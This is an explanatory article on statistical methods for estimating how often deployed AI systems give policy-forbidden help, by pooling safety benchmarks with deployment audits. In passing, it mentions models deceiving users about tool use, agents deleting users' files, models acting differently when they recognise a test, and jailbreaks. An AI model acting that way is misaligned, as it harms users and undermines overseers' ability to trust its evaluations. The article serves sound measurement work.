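# Combining safety benchmarks and deployment audits to estimate how often AI systems are misused

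## The misuse rate and the data that bear on it

Companies that run AI systems publish usage policies that list the kinds of help the system must not give, such as instructions for making a weapon or a script for a fraud. Some users ask for such help anyway, and some of them get it. Developers and regulators want to know how often that happens in real use, but the cases are so rare that a random sample of real conversations may contain only a handful, or none. Researchers have also built test sets of harmful requests, and running a model through those can produce thousands of failures. Both kinds of data concern the same system and roughly the same conduct, so the test sets might make an estimate from the small random sample more precise.

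Statisticians have a theory, known as transportability or data fusion, of when data from different populations can be combined into one estimate. Whether it helps estimate the misuse rate depends on how test prompts differ from real traffic, and on whether anyone knows that difference well enough to correct for it.

### What the rate measures

The misuse rate is the share of interactions, in a stated deployment and period, in which the system gives help that its usage policy forbids. It equals the attempt rate multiplied by the compliance rate. The attempt rate is the share of interactions in which users ask for forbidden help, and the compliance rate is the share of those attempts in which the system provides it. If 130 of every 100,000 interactions contained an attempt and the system complied with 11% of them, the misuse rate would be 14.3 per 100,000.

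Many published safety scores are compliance rates measured on requests that an evaluator picked. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model called Beam refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful test requests, leaving 11.1% as failures. That 11.1% cannot simply be used as the compliance rate in real traffic, because it depends on the mix of requests. Beam turned away 94.7% of the clearly harmful requests but only 83.4% of the gray-area ones, so a test set with more of the clear cases would have produced a better score for the same model. Such test sets also contain no information about the attempt rate.

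An "interaction" can be a single turn, a whole conversation or everything an account does in a week, and the measured rate depends on which is used. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages but 0.07% of the users active in a given week. The gap is smaller in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which ran automatic detectors over chat logs and found that at least one detector fired on 4.96% of user turns and 6.82% of conversations. To pool a rate per turn with a rate per conversation, an analyst must first convert one into the other, which requires knowing how the bad turns cluster within conversations.

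Misuse also requires a user who wants what the policy forbids. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that operate a phone, and it separates misuse from cases where an agent harms its own user, for instance by deleting files, or obeys instructions that a third party has planted in a message or web page. The paper defines misuse by law and regulation, whereas the misuse rate uses the developer's policy, which may be narrower or broader. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracks both disallowed content and what it calls misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use. A misuse rate should exclude these misaligned actions because the user didn't ask for them.

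Counts of banned accounts are a poor measure of the misuse rate. The transparency page of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The January version of the page listed 1.45 million for the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). This increase does not show that misuse rose eightfold, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, and the count rises whenever the company searches harder for violations. A rate can't be calculated from the page either, since it gives no total number of accounts or conversations, and one ban may stand for one bad request or for thousands. Drug regulators face the same problem with voluntary reports of side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises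 against using the rate of such reports to say how frequent a side effect is.

### Audits, benchmarks and simulated deployments

In a deployment audit, someone draws a sample of real traffic by a stated rule and labels each conversation as misuse or not. If the sample is random, each kind of conversation appears in it about as often as in the traffic it came from. The estimated misuse rate applies only to that traffic. Developers hold the traffic, and outsiders rarely get to study it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation non-profit METR each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 to study their own questions. Anthropic believes these are the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. It left out its Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the results describe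 consumer use only.

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of chosen prompts, together with a way of scoring how often a model responds unsafely. Sun and colleagues built theirs from 144 violation cases in 34 official sources. They had a language model vary the cases across 27 phone apps, then narrowed 2,400 candidates by hand to 1,381 prompts. Harassment and abuse make up 38.1% of the original cases. That percentage reflects what authorities disclosed and what the researchers extracted, and there is no reason to expect phone users to ask for harassment in the same proportion. Public benchmarks are appealing largely because anyone with access to a model can run them. Developers also keep private ones. OpenAI wrote that error rates on its own tests of mental-health conversations, which it selected to be hard, "are not representative of average production traffic."

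A simulated deployment falls between the two. The developer takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has a new model write the next reply. A grader, usually another model, then labels the reply. The requests are real and come in realistic proportions, but users made them to the earlier model, and the simulation doesn't show what they would have done after the new reply. Here too, the developer holds the conversations, though Williams and colleagues got weaker but still informative forecasts from a public collection of chats.

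### How precise a rare rate can be

Random sampling protects an audit from bias but leaves it with sampling variance, the scatter that comes from having drawn one sample and not another. For rare events this is easy to work out. Suppose an audit of n conversations finds m positives, that is, cases of misuse. The estimated rate is m/n. Each conversation has only a tiny chance of being a positive, so m follows a Poisson distribution to a close approximation, and the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. The standard error of the count is then about √m. Dividing by the count itself gives the relative standard error:

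√m / m = 1/√m

The sample size has dropped out of the formula, so nine positives in a million conversations estimate the rate no more precisely, in relative terms, than nine in ten thousand. *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, by Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, derives the same formula for US death rates. For data from 1989 to 2022, the US statistical office printed an asterisk in place of any crude or age-specific death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths, which corresponds to a relative standard error of 23% or more. The cut-off is "somewhat arbitrary", in the paper's words, but it shows roughly what official statisticians considered too noisy to print. A relative standard error of 10% requires 100 positives.

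When an audit finds no positives, the formula doesn't work, but the audit still puts an upper bound on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no positives in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, applied the rule to Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of them work. They measured failures by the system rather than misuse by users, but the arithmetic is the same. A failure was a conversation with signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in which Ash offered no crisis resources, such as a hotline number. From 20,000 randomly sampled conversations, they drew 600 at random for clinicians to review without seeing the automatic screens' verdicts.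 Six of the 600 contained such signs, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. Zero failures in 600 conversations gives an upper bound of 3/600, or 0.50%, on the failure rate.

The bound from the random sample is loose. Stamatis and colleagues also used a language model to screen all 20,000 conversations and sent the doubtful ones to clinicians, who found three failures, or 0.015%. Allowing for failures the language model might have missed raises the estimate to 0.028%. The bound is 18 to 33 times as high as these figures. Stamatis and colleagues describe the bound as the same order of magnitude as a failure rate of 0.38%, but this similarity means little because the 0.38% is three failures among the 800 conversations that the language model flagged, while the bound applies to all conversations.

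A clinician would probably want to know how often Ash fails a user who is at risk. The random sample contains only six such cases. Ash succeeded in all six, but at 95% confidence its true failure rate could be as high as 46%. All the conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data for research, and they may differ from other users.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer can use recorded features such as topic to sort conversations into three groups, or strata: ordinary ones, ones on sensitive subjects, and ones that look like attacks on the system's safeguards. The developer audits 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and has a benchmark of 2,000 prompts.

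| Stratum | Share of traffic | Misuse rate per 100,000 | Positives expected in the audit | Share of benchmark | Benchmark prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 2 | 1.8 | 5% | 100 |
| Sensitive | 9% | 50 | 4.5 | 15% | 300 |
| Attack-like | 1% | 800 | 8.0 | 80% | 1,600 |
| All | 100% | 14.3 | 14.3 | 100% | 2,000 |

The overall rate is the average of the three rates, weighted by traffic: 0.90 × 2 + 0.09 × 50 + 0.01 × 800 = 14.3 per 100,000. The audit of 100,000 conversations would therefore find 14.3 positives on average, with a relative standard error of 1/√14.3, or 26%. If it found exactly 14, the Poisson method that Kochanek and colleagues describe for small counts would give a 95% interval from 7.7 to 23.5 per 100,000, a threefold range. Reducing the relative standard error to 10% would take about 700,000 conversations. An audit of 600, the size of the blinded review of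 Ash, would have a 92% chance of finding no positives.

More than half of the expected positives come from the attack-like 1% of traffic. The audit has only about 1,000 conversations there, while the benchmark, though far smaller overall, has 1,600 prompts. The main reason to pool the two is that the benchmark adds data where most of the misuse is.

### Two kinds of shift

Benchmark and traffic are different populations, and they can differ in two ways. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), which is about predictive algorithms that do worse in a new setting, splits the change into covariate shift (a difference in which cases occur) and outcome shift (a difference in how often a given kind of case ends in the outcome).

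The first case is covariate shift alone, where benchmark prompts in each stratum lead to misuse exactly as often as real conversations do. We would then expect about 13 positives in 2,000 benchmark prompts, a raw rate of 648 per 100,000, which is 45 times the rate in traffic. The whole gap comes from the different mix of prompts, so anyone who knows both sets of shares can correct for it by weighting each stratum by its share of traffic divided by its share of the benchmark. The weights are 18 for ordinary prompts, 0.6 for sensitive ones and 0.0125 for attack-like ones. Such a weight is called a density ratio, which is how many times as likely an observation is in one population as in the other.

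Outcome shift is a worse problem. Benchmark authors may keep a prompt because it made a model misbehave. For example, OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which Williams and colleagues use for comparison, are real user prompts that had previously done so. Suppose the invented benchmark's attack-like prompts were selected this way and succeed 8,000 times per 100,000, ten times as often as real attacks. Correcting the mix now gives 1.8 + 4.5 + 80 = 86.3 per 100,000, six times the true rate. A larger benchmark would reduce the sampling error but not this bias.

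The shift can also come from the system under test. Stamatis and colleagues also ran benchmarks on Ash, but they tested the bare model, without the separate risk classifier and crisis banner that users get. On 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, each repeated 100 times, the bare model gave potentially harmful replies 6.2% of the time. Even with thousands of responses, a benchmark's result can depend on a few choices of wording. The rate for the self-harm prompts rose from 0.4% to 10.0% after the follow-up message "This is for a presentation."

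Outcome shift may remain even after the mix is corrected. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) compared randomized experiments across sites and found that covariate shift could not fully explain the differences between them.

The target is the traffic whose misuse rate is wanted, and a source is any dataset used to learn about it. Pooling requires the analyst to know the shift between source and target. Under this known-shift condition, the density ratio between the two must be known, or known up to a few parameters that the data can estimate. The looser version comes from *Data fusion using weakly aligned sources* (Li, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023), which shows how to use imperfectly matching sources if the mismatch is "known up to finite-dimensional parameters", and tries the method on two HIV prevention trials. The paper calls such sources weakly aligned, a statistical term unrelated to aligning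 an AI with human aims.

Even a large shift can be corrected if the developer knows its size. If attack-like benchmark prompts were known to succeed ten times as often as real attacks, dividing by ten would correct the estimate. If the developer knew only that the benchmark and real traffic differ by a single factor that is the same in every stratum, the developer could estimate that factor from the audit. But that would use some or all of the audit's 14 or so positives, so pooling would be valid, although it might not make the estimate more precise.

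## When a rate measured in one population can be carried to another

Suppose doctors in Los Angeles run a trial and measure how well a treatment works in each age group. Doctors in New York City, where people are older on average, want to know how well it would work there. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use this example to introduce transportability, the question of when a finding from one population holds in another. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the New York doctors can get the right answer by averaging the Los Angeles effects, weighting each age group by its share of New York's population.

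For a misuse rate, the benchmark takes the place of Los Angeles and real traffic the place of New York. Recorded features such as topic, written x, take the place of age. The average is then

θ = Σ P(misuse | x, source) × P(x, target)

where θ is the misuse rate in the target and the sum runs over every value of x. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a transport formula. P(misuse | x, source) comes from the benchmark. P(x, target) is the share of traffic with features x, which a developer can find by sorting conversations, without labelling any of them for misuse.

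In the invented example with three strata, the formula gives the true rate of 14.3 per 100,000 if each stratum has the same misuse rate in the benchmark as in traffic. When this condition holds, the benchmark is an aligned source. Pearl and Bareinboim wrote the formula for treatment effects, but they note that the method also helps carry over non-experimental findings.

### Drawing where two populations differ

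A causal diagram joins variables with arrows from causes to effects. Pearl and Bareinboim turn it into a selection diagram by adding square nodes, labelled S, for the differences between two populations. An arrow runs from S to any variable whose causes might work differently in the two populations. To leave out an arrow is to assume that whatever produces that variable is the same in both. An analyst who draws an arrow from S to every variable has not assumed that the populations share anything, so no finding carries over from one to the other.

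*Variable selection for transportability* (2019) explains how to use such a diagram to choose covariates. The analyst draws the causes in the source population, adds the S nodes, and looks for variables that block every path from S to the outcome. In the paper's toy example, loosely based on a Finnish trial to prevent cognitive decline, high blood pressure and a gene variant called APOE-ε4 are enough to block these paths.

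For misuse, the simplest diagram in which transport works is S → topic → misuse. Topics appear in different proportions in the benchmark and in user traffic, but within a topic the system gives forbidden help equally often in both. The only path from S to misuse runs through topic, so holding topic fixed blocks it. Once we know a prompt's topic, knowing whether it came from the benchmark or from traffic doesn't change our estimate of the chance of misuse. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of covariates with this property S-admissible.

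Transport fails if we add an arrow directly from S to misuse, which represents outcome shift. Besides selected prompts and missing safeguards, this shift may occur because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Holding topic fixed does not remove the arrow, and no variable lies along it to adjust for. When the graph is only X → Y ← S, Pearl and Bareinboim call the effect of X on Y "trivially transportable", which means that an analyst can compute it from the target's data alone. For a misuse rate, those data are the audit.

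Transport can also fail when x is only a proxy for the variable that affects the outcome. In another version of the city example, the researchers record language skills instead of age. Skills don't affect how people respond to the treatment, but they are correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire the same skills at a younger age, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skills will tend to differ in age, and so in their response. If the two cities also have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles average applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting it by skill would introduce an error.

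Topic could easily be a stand-in of this sort. In real traffic, questions about lethal doses may come mostly from nurses and worried parents, while in a benchmark they may come mostly from imagined poisoners. The misuse rate for that topic would then differ between the benchmark and real traffic, even if the system treated each kind of user the same way in both.

The data can't show which diagram is right, because the age diagram and the language diagram can fit exactly the same observations while requiring different formulas, as Pearl and Bareinboim note. Analysts can measure how far x has shifted without any labels. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) does this by comparing the user prompts used to fine-tune 81 models with those used to evaluate them. But a measured shift in x is evidence only of an arrow from S to x. Without outcomes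 from the target, analysts can't test the assumption that there is no arrow from S to the outcome, as Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh stress in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023). A deployment audit does supply outcomes, but 14 positives across three strata allow only a weak test of that assumption.

Pearl and Bareinboim treat differences that come from how a sample was drawn as a separate problem. Benchmarks differ from traffic mostly because of sampling, but the transport formula still requires misuse to be independent of the population once x is fixed.

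### Covariate shift and label shift

The working diagram is a case of covariate shift, in which P(x) changes but P(misuse | x) stays the same. Under label shift, the overall share of misuse changes but P(x | misuse) stays the same, so misuse cases have the same distribution of x in both populations, and so do harmless cases.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates label shift with pneumonia. A model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, flags 5% of patients in January. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an outbreak, so P(disease | symptoms) has changed. Label shift suits this case because diseases cause symptoms, whereas covariate shift suits cases where the features cause the outcome.

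Under label shift, the correction uses a predictor whose error rates we know from the source. If it flags a share t of true cases and a share f of the others, then the share r that it flags in the target is θt + (1 − θ)f. Solving for the rate gives

θ = (r − f) / (t − f)

The predictor doesn't have to be accurate, but t and f must differ.

A request comes before its response, so covariate shift is the more natural assumption for misuse. Covariate shift holds exactly in the invented example. Label shift is badly wrong there, because attack-like conversations make up 56% of the misuse in traffic but 99% of the misuse in the benchmark. An analyst who assumed label shift and used "attack-like" as the flag would get a negative misuse rate. Label shift describes a grader better, because misuse in a response causes the grader to flag it.

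### Three estimators

There are three standard ways to turn the transport formula into an estimate. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) compare them for prediction models in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*. They take a lung cancer diagnosis model built from trial data and estimate its average error among everyone in the US who is eligible for screening. They have outcomes for the trial participants but only covariates for the wider population. The same formulas estimate a misuse rate if we count each misuse case as an error of 1 and every other case as 0.

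Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, explain why the uncorrected average misleads. They call a covariate a prediction error modifier if the size of the model's errors varies with it. When such a covariate is more common in one population than the other, the average error differs too, even if the model does equally well on the same kind of case in both. In the invented example, the stratum is a prediction error modifier.

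Suppose the benchmark has n prompts, with features xᵢ and labels yᵢ (1 for misuse, 0 otherwise), and the developer has N unlabelled conversations with features xⱼ. Reweighting multiplies each benchmark label by w(x), the density ratio of traffic to benchmark:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) yᵢ

When x is complicated, such as text, estimating the two densities separately is hard. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh instead estimate the probability that an item with features x comes from the source, and use the odds that it comes from the target as the weight. These odds depend on how many items the analyst collected from each population, so the analyst has to rescale them by a constant. Reweighting doesn't require knowing how misuse depends on x, but it gives a biased answer if the weights are wrong.

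The outcome-model estimator fits a model m(x) to the benchmark that predicts the chance of misuse from the features. It then averages the predictions over real conversations:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ m(xⱼ)

This requires no weights, but a wrong m biases the answer.

The doubly robust estimator combines the two:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ m(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ)(yᵢ − m(xᵢ))

The doubly robust estimator starts with the estimate from the outcome model, m, and adds a weighted average of m's errors (observed minus predicted) on the benchmark. If m is right, the errors average to zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the weighted average estimates m's average error in the target population, so adding it cancels the bias.

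The table below shows each estimator's average result per 100,000 in the invented example. The wrong outcome model predicts the benchmark's raw rate of 648 in every stratum, and the wrong weights all equal 1. In the last column, the weights are right and m fits the benchmark perfectly, but attack-like benchmark prompts succeed ten times as often as real attacks.

| Estimator | Right weights, wrong model | Wrong weights, right model | Both wrong | Source not aligned |
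|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 14.3 | 648 | 648 | 86.3 |
| Outcome model | 648 | 14.3 | 648 | 86.3 |
| Doubly robust | 14.3 | 14.3 | 648 | 86.3 |

The doubly robust estimator protects against an error in one of its two models, but all three estimators take P(misuse | x) from the source, so they are equally wrong when it differs in the target.

The doubly robust estimator also helps when both models are slightly wrong, because its bias depends on the product of their errors. If every weight and every predicted rate is 10% off, reweighting or the outcome model alone could be wrong by 10%, but the doubly robust estimate is off by at most 1%. The methods all give the same number when there are just three strata and the rate in each is estimated separately, but the choice between them matters when x is text.

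A bad correction can be far worse than none, as one test in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) shows. The test applied the estimators to ratings of conversations from PRISM, a collection of real users' conversations with AI. Users in the source conversations were instructed to bring up controversial topics, and users in the target conversations were not. GPT-5 rated the conversations from 1 to 100 in place of human raters. Averaged over the test conditions, the uncorrected source average missed the true target mean by 1.3 points. Reweighting missed it by 25.5 points, and its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value.

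The best doubly robust version missed by 0.46 points, and its intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. It learns the weights directly, whereas the standard version fits separate models and divides one by the other, which is unstable on text. On a second dataset, with human ratings of harm, the direct version's intervals contained the true value 86% of the time, compared with 32% for the standard version. Guerdan and colleagues also had to correct for raters who dropped out, which isn't necessary for a benchmark with complete labels. But misuse is probably a harder case, because nearly all misuse labels are zero, while every rating on a 100-point scale carries some information.

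### What reweighting costs

Exact alignment removes the bias, but the reweighted benchmark turns out to be very imprecise. The variance is easy to work out for the invented example. Each prompt contributes w × y to the average. Misuse is rare, so the variance of that contribution is close to the mean of w²y. A stratum with traffic share q, benchmark share b and misuse rate p has weight q/b, and it adds b × (q/b)² × p = q²p/b. For samples of size n, the variances are therefore about

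reweighted benchmark: (Σ q²p/b) / n

audit: (Σ qp) / n

The weights are squared, as they are when *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) estimates deployment-weighted scores for language models.

In units of 1 per 100,000, the benchmark's sum over the three strata is 32.4 + 2.7 + 0.1 = 35.2, and the audit's sum is 14.3. Each benchmark prompt therefore counts as 14.3/35.2, or 0.41, of an audited conversation. All 2,000 prompts count as about 810 conversations, less than 1% of the 100,000 in the audit.

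Nearly all of this variance comes from the ordinary stratum, where the benchmark has only 100 prompts to represent 90% of traffic. One misuse case among them would add 900 per 100,000 to the estimate, and the chance of seeing one is 0.2%. The sensitive prompts will probably contain no misuse either. In about 86% of runs, every positive in the benchmark comes from the attack-like stratum, and the estimate in those runs averages 8 per 100,000, below the true 14.3. Reweighting gives 14.3 on average only because occasional runs produce estimates that are far too high.

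The benchmark's 1,600 attack-like prompts are still useful, and they are more useful when an analyst combines the benchmark with the audit stratum by stratum, using the audit to cover ordinary traffic.

### Overlap

If the benchmark had no ordinary prompts, the weight for that stratum would be 0.90 divided by zero, which is undefined. Transport therefore requires overlap, also called positivity, which Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh describe informally as the condition that "every covariate pattern in the target population can occur in the source". The benchmark can still include kinds of prompts that users never send, because those get a weight of zero.

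An empty stratum may not produce an error message. If the analyst adds up the remaining strata, the estimate is 4.5 + 8 = 12.5 per 100,000, which leaves out misuse in ordinary traffic. If the software rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, as many programs do, the estimate becomes 125 per 100,000. That is the correct rate for the 10% of traffic that the benchmark covers, but it is almost nine times the rate for all traffic. An outcome model would also produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from the other strata to ordinary conversations. To avoid these errors, the analyst can either get the ordinary stratum's rate from the audit or state a narrower target.

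A nearly empty stratum also makes the estimate less precise, because b is in the denominator of the variance. If ordinary prompts made up 1% of the benchmark instead of 5%, and attack-like prompts made up the difference, the 2,000 prompts would give an estimate only about as precise as one from 170 audited conversations.

Overlap also limits how much detail x can include. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) reweights an existing coding benchmark to predict a model's score on a new one. It starts from the premise that, for a fixed model and scoring method, expected performance depends only on the distribution of prompts. So if x is the entire input, and the same system and grader handle both sources, P(misuse | x) is the same in both by construction, even if the benchmark's prompts were selected for breaking a model. But hardly any real conversation matches a benchmark prompt word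 for word, so there is almost no overlap. Grouping inputs into coarse strata restores the overlap but makes it less plausible that P(misuse | x) is the same in both sources, because attack-like prompts in a benchmark may be more skilful than attack-like messages in traffic.

Carrying a rate over is even harder for multi-turn conversations, because what a user types next depends on the system's last reply. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that past conversations alone can't identify the process that produces later inputs. A change to the system could therefore change P(x, target) as well.

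### When only summaries of the traffic are available

Outside researchers can run a public benchmark, but they rarely have individual conversations to compare it with. A developer might still publish the share of traffic on each topic. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026) shows how to carry a result over to a target population when the only data on that population are averages like these.

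They begin with an existing method called entropy balancing. It gives each benchmark prompt a weight pᵢ, with the weights adding up to one, so that the benchmark's weighted averages equal the published ones. Many sets of weights will do this, and the method picks the set closest to equal weights by minimising Σ n pᵢ log(n pᵢ). The solution has the form

pᵢ ∝ exp(λ · Φ(xᵢ))

where Φ(x) lists the features with published averages and λ is a set of fitted coefficients. The estimate is correct in large samples if the logarithm of the density ratio is linear in those features, or if the expected outcome is.

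If the developer in the invented example published the traffic shares of all three strata, entropy balancing would reproduce the weights of 18, 0.6 and 0.0125, and the estimate would again average 14.3 per 100,000. If the developer published only that 1% of traffic is attack-like, the method would divide the other 99% between ordinary and sensitive prompts in the benchmark's own proportions, one to three. The estimate would then average 45.6, more than three times the true rate, because the method would treat about 74% of traffic as sensitive when the real share is 9%.

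Sheng and colleagues propose a more flexible method in which the analyst chooses a formula for the density ratio and estimates its few unknown parameters from the published averages. The formula can include features, or combinations of features, whose averages are unpublished. The method also allows for sampling error in the published averages. In simulations where the true ratio depended on an interaction between two covariates, and the published averages left that interaction out, entropy balancing had a bias that didn't shrink with more data. The new method, with the correct formula, had little bias, and its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

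The analyst has to know the right formula, though, which is the known-shift condition again. If there are more published averages than parameters, Sheng and colleagues' test can detect some wrong formulas. But the test compares only covariates, so it can't detect a difference in how often a given kind of request ends in misuse. To sort benchmark prompts into the same strata, an outsider would also need the developer's rule for assigning topics.

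### Attempts and compliance

So far the invented benchmark has had the same misuse rate as traffic within each stratum. This is generous to real benchmarks, and splitting the rate into attempts and compliance shows why. Let a(x) and c(x) be the attempt rate and the compliance rate for real interactions with features x. Then

θ = Σ P(x, target) × a(x) × c(x)

In a benchmark of harmful requests, every prompt is an attempt by design, so a(x) is 1 whatever users do. For the misuse rates to match within a stratum, the benchmark would need the same proportion of harmless prompts as traffic, which could be set only if the attempt rate were already known. With an attempt rate of 130 per 100,000 and a compliance rate of 11%, a benchmark made up only of attempts would record 11,000 failures per 100,000 prompts, about 770 times the true misuse rate, and adjusting for topic wouldn't correct the difference.

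A benchmark can therefore help estimate c(x) at best, and a(x) has to come from traffic. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) does a rough version of this calculation for 20 older models, multiplying each model's failure rate on a benchmark by how common each category of content is in WildChat, a public collection of about a million user queries. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 82.6% of the benchmark's sexual requests and 84.7% of its requests about violence and extremism. Sexual content makes up 5.93% of WildChat, and violence and extremism make up 0.79%, so the estimated frequencies of failure are 1.03% and 0.12%.

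The paper presents these figures as an illustration, not as precise estimates, and warns that WildChat is not a representative sample. The figures are probably not misuse rates either, since a usage policy may allow some of the content in a category. The calculation also assumes that models refuse WildChat users' requests as often as benchmark prompts.

Attempt rates can be hard to estimate even roughly. The paper's second illustration, on copyright, required an estimate of how many jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) ask for copyrighted material. No reliable figure existed, so the paper used the frequency of all jailbreaks, about 1% of queries.

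Attempts are easier to count than misuse because there are more of them. An audit of 100,000 conversations would find about 130 attempts, which gives the attempt rate a relative standard error of 1/√130, or 9%. A larger benchmark can't reduce that error. It could make the compliance rate more precise, but the transport condition applies there too, with real attempts as the target population. The analyst has to reweight the benchmark to match the mix of attempts that users make, and within each stratum the system must comply with benchmark prompts as often as it complies with users. A benchmark built only from prompts that worked would also fail that condition.

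## How much precision pooling can add

Correcting a source for its differences from the target removes bias, but the estimate may still be imprecise. In the invented example, the 2,000 reweighted benchmark prompts counted as only about 810 audited conversations. A better estimator might be more precise with the same data, so it helps to know the smallest variance any estimator could reach. Statisticians have worked out this limit for pooled data, both for sources that match part of the target exactly and for sources with a shift the analyst has to estimate.

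### Influence functions and the efficiency bound

The idea is easiest to see with a common outcome. Suppose a health agency surveys n randomly chosen adults in a town and records whether each has high blood pressure (y = 1) or not (y = 0). It estimates the town's rate θ by averaging the y values, so the error of the estimate is also an average:

θ̂ − θ = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ)

Each person adds yᵢ − θ to the sum. This contribution is the estimator's influence function. Other estimators have more complicated formulas, but in large samples the error of nearly every standard one is close to an average of the same kind:

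θ̂ − θ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ φ(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is everything the agency recorded about person i, and φ is the influence function, which averages zero over the population. The variance of the estimate is therefore about Var(φ)/n, so the most precise estimator is the one whose influence function varies least.

The efficiency bound is the smallest Var(φ) that any regular estimator can reach. Requiring regularity excludes estimators that do well only at particular true values. Hodges' estimator, for example, equals zero whenever the sample mean is close to zero. It is extremely precise if the true value is zero, but it does worse than the sample mean if the true value is small but not zero.

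*Semiparametric Efficient Fusion of Individual Data and Summary Statistics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviews how the efficiency bound is built up from simpler models. If a model has only a few unknown numbers, the Cramér–Rao bound gives the smallest possible variance for an estimator. A realistic model lets the distribution take almost any shape, and it contains many of these small models. An estimator that works under the realistic model has to work under every small model that includes the truth, so its variance can't be lower than the highest of their Cramér–Rao bounds, which is the efficiency bound.

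A true assumption can make an estimate more precise by ruling out some of the small models. If it rules out the hardest ones, the bound falls; otherwise, the bound stays the same.

Suppose half the town's adults are under 50, with a rate of 10%, and the other half are older, with a rate of 50%. The overall rate is 30%, and the influence function y − θ has variance 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. We can split it in two, writing p(x) for the rate in age group x:

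y − θ = (y − p(x)) + (p(x) − θ)

The first part, with variance 0.17, is the scatter of individuals around the rate for their own age group. The second part, with variance 0.04, comes from chance variation in how many older people are sampled. If the agency knows the exact age mix from a census, it can weight the two groups to their correct shares, which removes the second part. The bound then falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the same gain as surveying 24% more people.

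*Visually Communicating and Teaching Intuition for Influence Functions* (2018) explains that partial knowledge of a distribution allows a set of influence functions for the same quantity, instead of just one. In the example, y − θ and y − p(x) both belong to this set once the agency knows the age mix. The efficient influence function is the one with the smallest variance.

The bound depends on the population and the assumptions, not on the estimator. *Is External Information Useful for Data Fusion?* (2025) uses this to assess how much precision outside data could add before anyone acquires them. Valid outside information makes the model smaller, so it never raises the bound. But it may leave the bound unchanged, in which case the extra data can't improve the best achievable precision.

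### Sources that match part of the target

A source can be right about one part of a distribution and wrong about another. In 2023 Li and Luedtke published a general theory for this situation. It begins by factoring the target distribution into a chain of conditional distributions:

q(z₁) × q(z₂ | z₁) × q(z₃ | z₁, z₂) × …

The analyst estimates each factor using only the sources aligned with it. In the transport formula, a simple case, the distribution of features comes from the target and the outcome given those features comes from the source.

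Suppose the agency surveyed 1,000 adults in the first town, and another agency surveyed 1,000 in a second town where 80% of adults are under 50. Within each age group, the rates of high blood pressure are the same in both towns. The second survey can then improve the estimates of these rates, but not the estimate of the first town's age mix. Using both surveys reduces the variance of the estimate for the first town by 30%, from 21.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 14.7 × 10⁻⁵. However large the second survey is, the variance can't fall below 4.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is the part due to the age mix.

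Li and Luedtke derived the efficiency bound for this kind of pooling and showed how to construct estimators that reach it. In their simulations, these estimators were much more efficient than the natural alternatives.

Their theory requires all the sources to fit a single ordering of the variables. Graham, Carone and Rotnitzky (2024), in *Towards a Unified Theory for Semiparametric Data Fusion with Individual-Level Data*, remove this requirement. One of their examples is a cheap test for a disease that sometimes gives the wrong result. A survey of the target population records the test result V and covariates X, while a validation study elsewhere also records who is really ill. The survey gives the distribution of test results in the target, and the validation study gives the distribution of test results among people known to be ill or well. These belong to different orderings, but together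 they determine the prevalence, which is the average over the survey of

(V − f(X)) / (t(X) − f(X))

where t and f are the shares of ill and healthy people with covariates X who test positive. This is the correction for label shift again, applied separately at each level of the covariates.

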